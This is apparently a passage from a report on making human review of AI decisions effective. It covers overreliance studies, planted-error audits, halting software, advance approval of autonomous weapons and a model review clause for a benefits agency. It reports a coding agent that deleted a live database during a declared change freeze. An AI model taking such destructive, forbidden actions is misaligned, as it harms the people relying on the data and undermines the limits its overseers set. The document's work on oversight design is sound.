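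Researchers have tested this term more than any other in the table, with mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people on "cognitive forcing", or designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an AI's answer. Three such designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study also copied fewer bad suggestions when they had to answer first.

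The order also matters when people read summaries. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary and customers' reviews of four products. The summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews. Reading the reviews second could still change a first impression, but reading the summary second could not. This suggests that a clerk who has seen the software's two-line reason still benefits from opening the file. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so an agency should not rely on clerks' assurances that they make up their own minds.

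Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing designs can also make people rely less on an AI's correct answers, which cancels the gain. People often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

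A trial found no clear advantage to doctors seeing an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher. They spent roughly ten and a half minutes on each case, and the doctors who answered first took about a minute longer, though that difference could also be due to chance.

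In the trial, doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the doctors' answers influenced it. To keep the two judgements separate, an agency should store the software's recommendation before the clerk enters hers and never send her entry to the model.

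These results support recording a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation where the main worry is that people will copy wrong recommendations, as it is in the benefits office. They don't show that doing so makes decisions more accurate in general. Recording a judgement first may also help preserve patients' trust in doctors who use AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about invented consultations distrusted doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor had formed a view before seeing its output.

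The clerk at the benefits office receives only files that the software has marked "stop", so hiding the recommendation achieves nothing if she knows how files are selected. The agency would have to mix in files that the software had not marked. If these made up a quarter of her work, she would have time to review only 27 recommendations a day instead of 36, but she might also find some ineligible claimants whom the software had missed.

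The agency also has to decide what happens when the two judgements differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule under which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. They reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

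The tie-break rule's advantage came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while an independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. This is because people and AI often find the same cases hard. An agency that mainly wants to avoid stopping payments wrongly should therefore not let a tie-breaker side with the software straight away. If the first clerk would continue the payment, the agency should keep paying while it asks the claimant for an explanation.

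### Measuring what reviewers catch

An auditor can plant files with known errors among a clerk's ordinary work and count how many she catches. Hopkins, Ghanem, and Kasneci and Kasneci all recommend some test of this kind. Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research in which experts who had stopped checking reliable automation became vigilant again when its reliability varied. But using planted errors to improve attention in an office like this one is still mostly a proposal.

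A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a clerk catches errors. If she catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. If the whole team catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The results are therefore better evidence about the office than about any one clerk. At ten minutes each, 100 planted files take nearly 17 hours of staff time. The files should belong to invented claimants, so that a missed error cannot stop a real person's payment.

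Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the software's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

shared-failure ratio = share of the software's own errors that reviewers miss ÷ share of independently planted errors that they miss.

If clerks miss 20% of planted errors but 30% of the software's own errors, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the clerks and the software tend to fail on the same cases, perhaps because the clerks have learned from the software what a suspicious claim looks like. To calculate the ratio, someone has to thoroughly re-examine a random sample of real decisions, and do it again after every software update.

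That sample also gives the software's error rate, which the agency can compare with how often clerks override it. Suppose 120 of 1,200 recommendations are wrong. If the clerks reject 12, they have caught at most one error in ten. If they reject 120, some of those may have been correct, so the comparison can show that review is failing, but not that it is working. If the agency set a 10% override rate as a target, clerks could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

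Ghanem goes further and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing. That is too strong when the person has reviewed only a few recommendations. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a clerk who reviews 20 has about an 82% chance of seeing no errors.

Reviewers also need to know what counts as a mistake and what happened to their corrections. The tutors Faas and colleagues followed found the work repetitive and were unsure how the AI assistant was supposed to behave. One noticed a problem in one conversation and its opposite in another. After the researchers made several changes, including comments on the tutors' feedback and a page for sharing examples, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. They still wanted to know whether their work had improved the assistant. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors, so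 it supports giving clerks feedback to improve their job, but only perhaps to improve the review.

### Halts, refusals and records

If the clerks discover that the software misreads addresses, switching it off is better than rejecting each bad recommendation. Ghanem wants organisations to practise halting a system and record how long it takes, since the halt has to work before the harm occurs. The benefits agency would have to halt its software before the evening payment run. A drill delays work by a few hours, and a real halt does more harm because some ineligible claimants keep receiving benefits. Whoever designs the halt must also make sure that existing payments continue during it.

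Few clerks will use these powers if doing so harms their careers, as the Polish employment service's experience suggests. Kasneci and Kasneci include "organizational protection" in what a reviewer needs. The agency could agree not to count rejections in performance reviews and to let someone outside the clerk's chain of command judge any complaint about them. This remains a proposal, supported by cases where managers discouraged overrides, and it would make it harder for managers to deal with a clerk who rejected everything to avoid trouble.

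Good records make the other terms enforceable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which AI outputs people reviewed, how much AI helped with the review, which defects turned up later, and how long each took to find. For the benefits agency, the most useful entries would be the model version, what the clerk saw, her first and final decisions, and any error found later.

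Hopkins would also tie each approval to a specific version of the document. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer said he had removed invented authorities from an AI-written draft, but the uncorrected draft still went to the court. An outside auditor should choose which records to inspect, because the agency could otherwise pick its most careful decisions. The records would contain claimants' private information and a detailed account of each clerk's working day, so the auditor's access needs limits.

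Finally, a named official has to answer for the caseload and the other conditions of review. Ghanem thinks this person should be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. Experiments found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for accuracy, but those people were doing the task themselves, so applying the finding to a senior official is only a plausible guess. The official also needs a budget for more clerks and the power to halt the software, because otherwise they would be blamed for conditions they could not change.

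### Decisions too fast for any review

If a ship's radar first detects a missile at 25 kilometres and the missile travels one kilometre a second, the crew has 25 seconds to respond. If a competent officer needs a minute to judge the target, no review clause can give them enough time. Someone has to decide beforehand what the ship's defences may shoot at, where, for how long and under what conditions, and then be accountable for that decision.

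The United States has defended this approach for autonomous weapons generally. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it argued that weapons should help carry out their commanders' intentions and that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows people to exercise that judgement before the engagement. It also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. A commander who has time to study the area and consult a lawyer may judge better than an officer who has to press a button within seconds.

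The objection is that nobody can foresee every case. In the earlier example, a commander sends an aircraft to circle over a valley for two hours and attack any radar it finds. After ninety minutes, the enemy parks a mobile radar in the courtyard of a hospital. The radar fits every condition she set, but she would probably have refused to attack it there. Soldiers who surrender are an even harder case, because a machine would have to recognise the surrender before it could carry out an order to spare them.

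The commander can reduce this risk by approving a smaller area and a shorter time, so that what she knew at launch is likely to still be true when the aircraft attacks. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended legal limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of such attacks, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. With tight limits, the aircraft will miss some genuine targets, but a two-hour approval is hard to defend if the enemy can move a radar in ten minutes.

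Advance approval is therefore much easier to justify for missile defence than for attacks on people. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at a kilometre a second, and the crew may die if they wait. But the British jet that a Patriot battery shot down shows that limits set in advance can be too broad even in air defence. The officers who approve the criteria should have to explain afterwards why they approved them and what they knew about friendly aircraft nearby.

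Software firms face a milder form of the problem when an attack on their network outpaces any human response. Ghanem suggests that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions the machine may take alone because the organisation can quickly undo them. Technical limits are safer than instructions for this purpose. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The platform recovered the data from a saved copy, and the platform's owner then automatically separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Ghanem says that physical systems need separate treatment. A missile launch cannot be undone, so a weapon's limits on target, place and time have to provide the protection that a backup provides in software.

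### Whether review costs lives by slowing decisions

Sometimes it does. Ignoring the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject, a review prevents more harm than it causes when

error rate × share of errors stopped × harm of one error > harm of delaying one case.

In the benefits office, 10% of recommendations were wrong and the clerks caught a quarter of those errors, so review prevented one wrongful loss of payment in every 40 cases. Review was worthwhile if such a loss is more than 40 times as bad as delaying one decision. That seems likely, since a delay usually means only that the agency pays someone for another day or two. If a hospital alarm was wrong 1% of the time and its reviewers caught the same share of errors, an error would have to be more than 400 times as bad as a delay for review to be worthwhile. A minute's delay could kill a patient, while a false alarm wastes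 a team's time, so the hospital should send the team at once and review the alarm later.

A review clause should therefore specify what happens if nobody decides in time, and that default should be the less harmful outcome. Organisations should also state the consequences of a delay before they use it to justify haste. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. The waiting is an expense and a competitive disadvantage for the company, but a few hours' delay to a programming task does not cause deaths.

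### Whether a less accurate person should overrule the machine

In the doctors' trial, the AI alone had the highest average score, though its lead over the doctors who used it was too small to be reliable. People also reject good advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time. If tests show that an agency's reviewers cause more harm than they prevent, the agency should stop letting them override individual recommendations, at least until it improves their training or information.

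A reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still be worth listening to. If the benefits clerks performed like the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos, about two in three of their objections would be mistaken. Acting on those objections would still do more good than harm if wrongly stopping a payment is a little more than twice as bad as wrongly continuing one. The clerk may also have information about a claimant that the software lacks, such as where his sister's flat is.

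The software's accuracy matters when the agency decides whether to use it and whether clerks should be able to overrule it, but it does not determine who must answer for the result. Suppose the software improved until only 12 of 1,200 recommendations were wrong, and the agency lawfully removed the clerks. Twelve people would still lose money they were entitled to. Telling them that the system is right 99% of the time would not explain their cases or restore their payments. The official who chose the software would have to do both and justify the choice before the tribunal.

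Ghanem reaches a similar conclusion about software security. He argues that people must decide what a system is for, answer for what it does and be able to stop it, but that they can do all this without approving each action. Adding a clerk to a very accurate system makes nobody more accountable if she can't explain its recommendations. When she overrules the software, she should have to give her reasons, because she can also be wrong.

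### A clause for the benefits agency

The agency could replace "a trained officer must approve each decision" with these terms in its contract with the integrator:

1. The agency may stop a payment on the software's recommendation only after a trained officer has checked the claimant's file and the population register. Until then, the payment continues.
2. An officer reviews at most 36 files a day, at least a quarter of which the software has not marked. The system hides any recommendation until she has recorded her own decision. If she would continue the payment, the agency may stop it only after hearing the claimant.
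3. The agency may not penalise an officer for rejecting a recommendation in good faith.
4. The integrator gives 14 days' notice of every change to the model and lists the kinds of case it may affect. The head of benefits can suspend all recommendations before the next payment run, and tests this power every quarter.
5. An outside auditor, whom the agency cannot dismiss, chooses which logs to inspect and plants 100 faulty files each quarter. The head of benefits publishes the results and answers to parliament for them.
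6. If the agency breaks terms 1 to 3, or its officers catch fewer than 70 planted errors, it stops acting on recommendations until the auditor is satisfied. Within five working days it restores every payment that it stopped in breach of these terms, and reviews those cases again. If the integrator failed to give notice of a change, it pays for the errors that followed. Claimants may enforce this term.

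The pass mark of 70 allows for chance. A team that catches 80% of planted errors on average would score below 80 in almost half of its tests, but below 70 in fewer than one in a hundred.

The clause would be expensive. Four officers could review 108 recommendations a day, of which about 11 would be wrong. If they caught 80% of those, about two wrongful stops a day would remain, compared with 90 under the hurried review. But almost 1,100 recommendations would go unreviewed each day, and about 980 people who no longer qualified would keep their payments for longer. The agency would need 45 officers to review all 1,200 recommendations. It might reasonably decide to use the software on fewer claims instead.

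The man who moved to his sister's flat would have had a much better chance under these terms. An officer would have had ten minutes and the register to check his case, and she would have recorded her decision without seeing a recommendation. If she had missed the mistake because her manager had given her 300 files that day, the man could have had his payment restored by showing that the agency had exceeded the cap, without proving what was wrong with the model.
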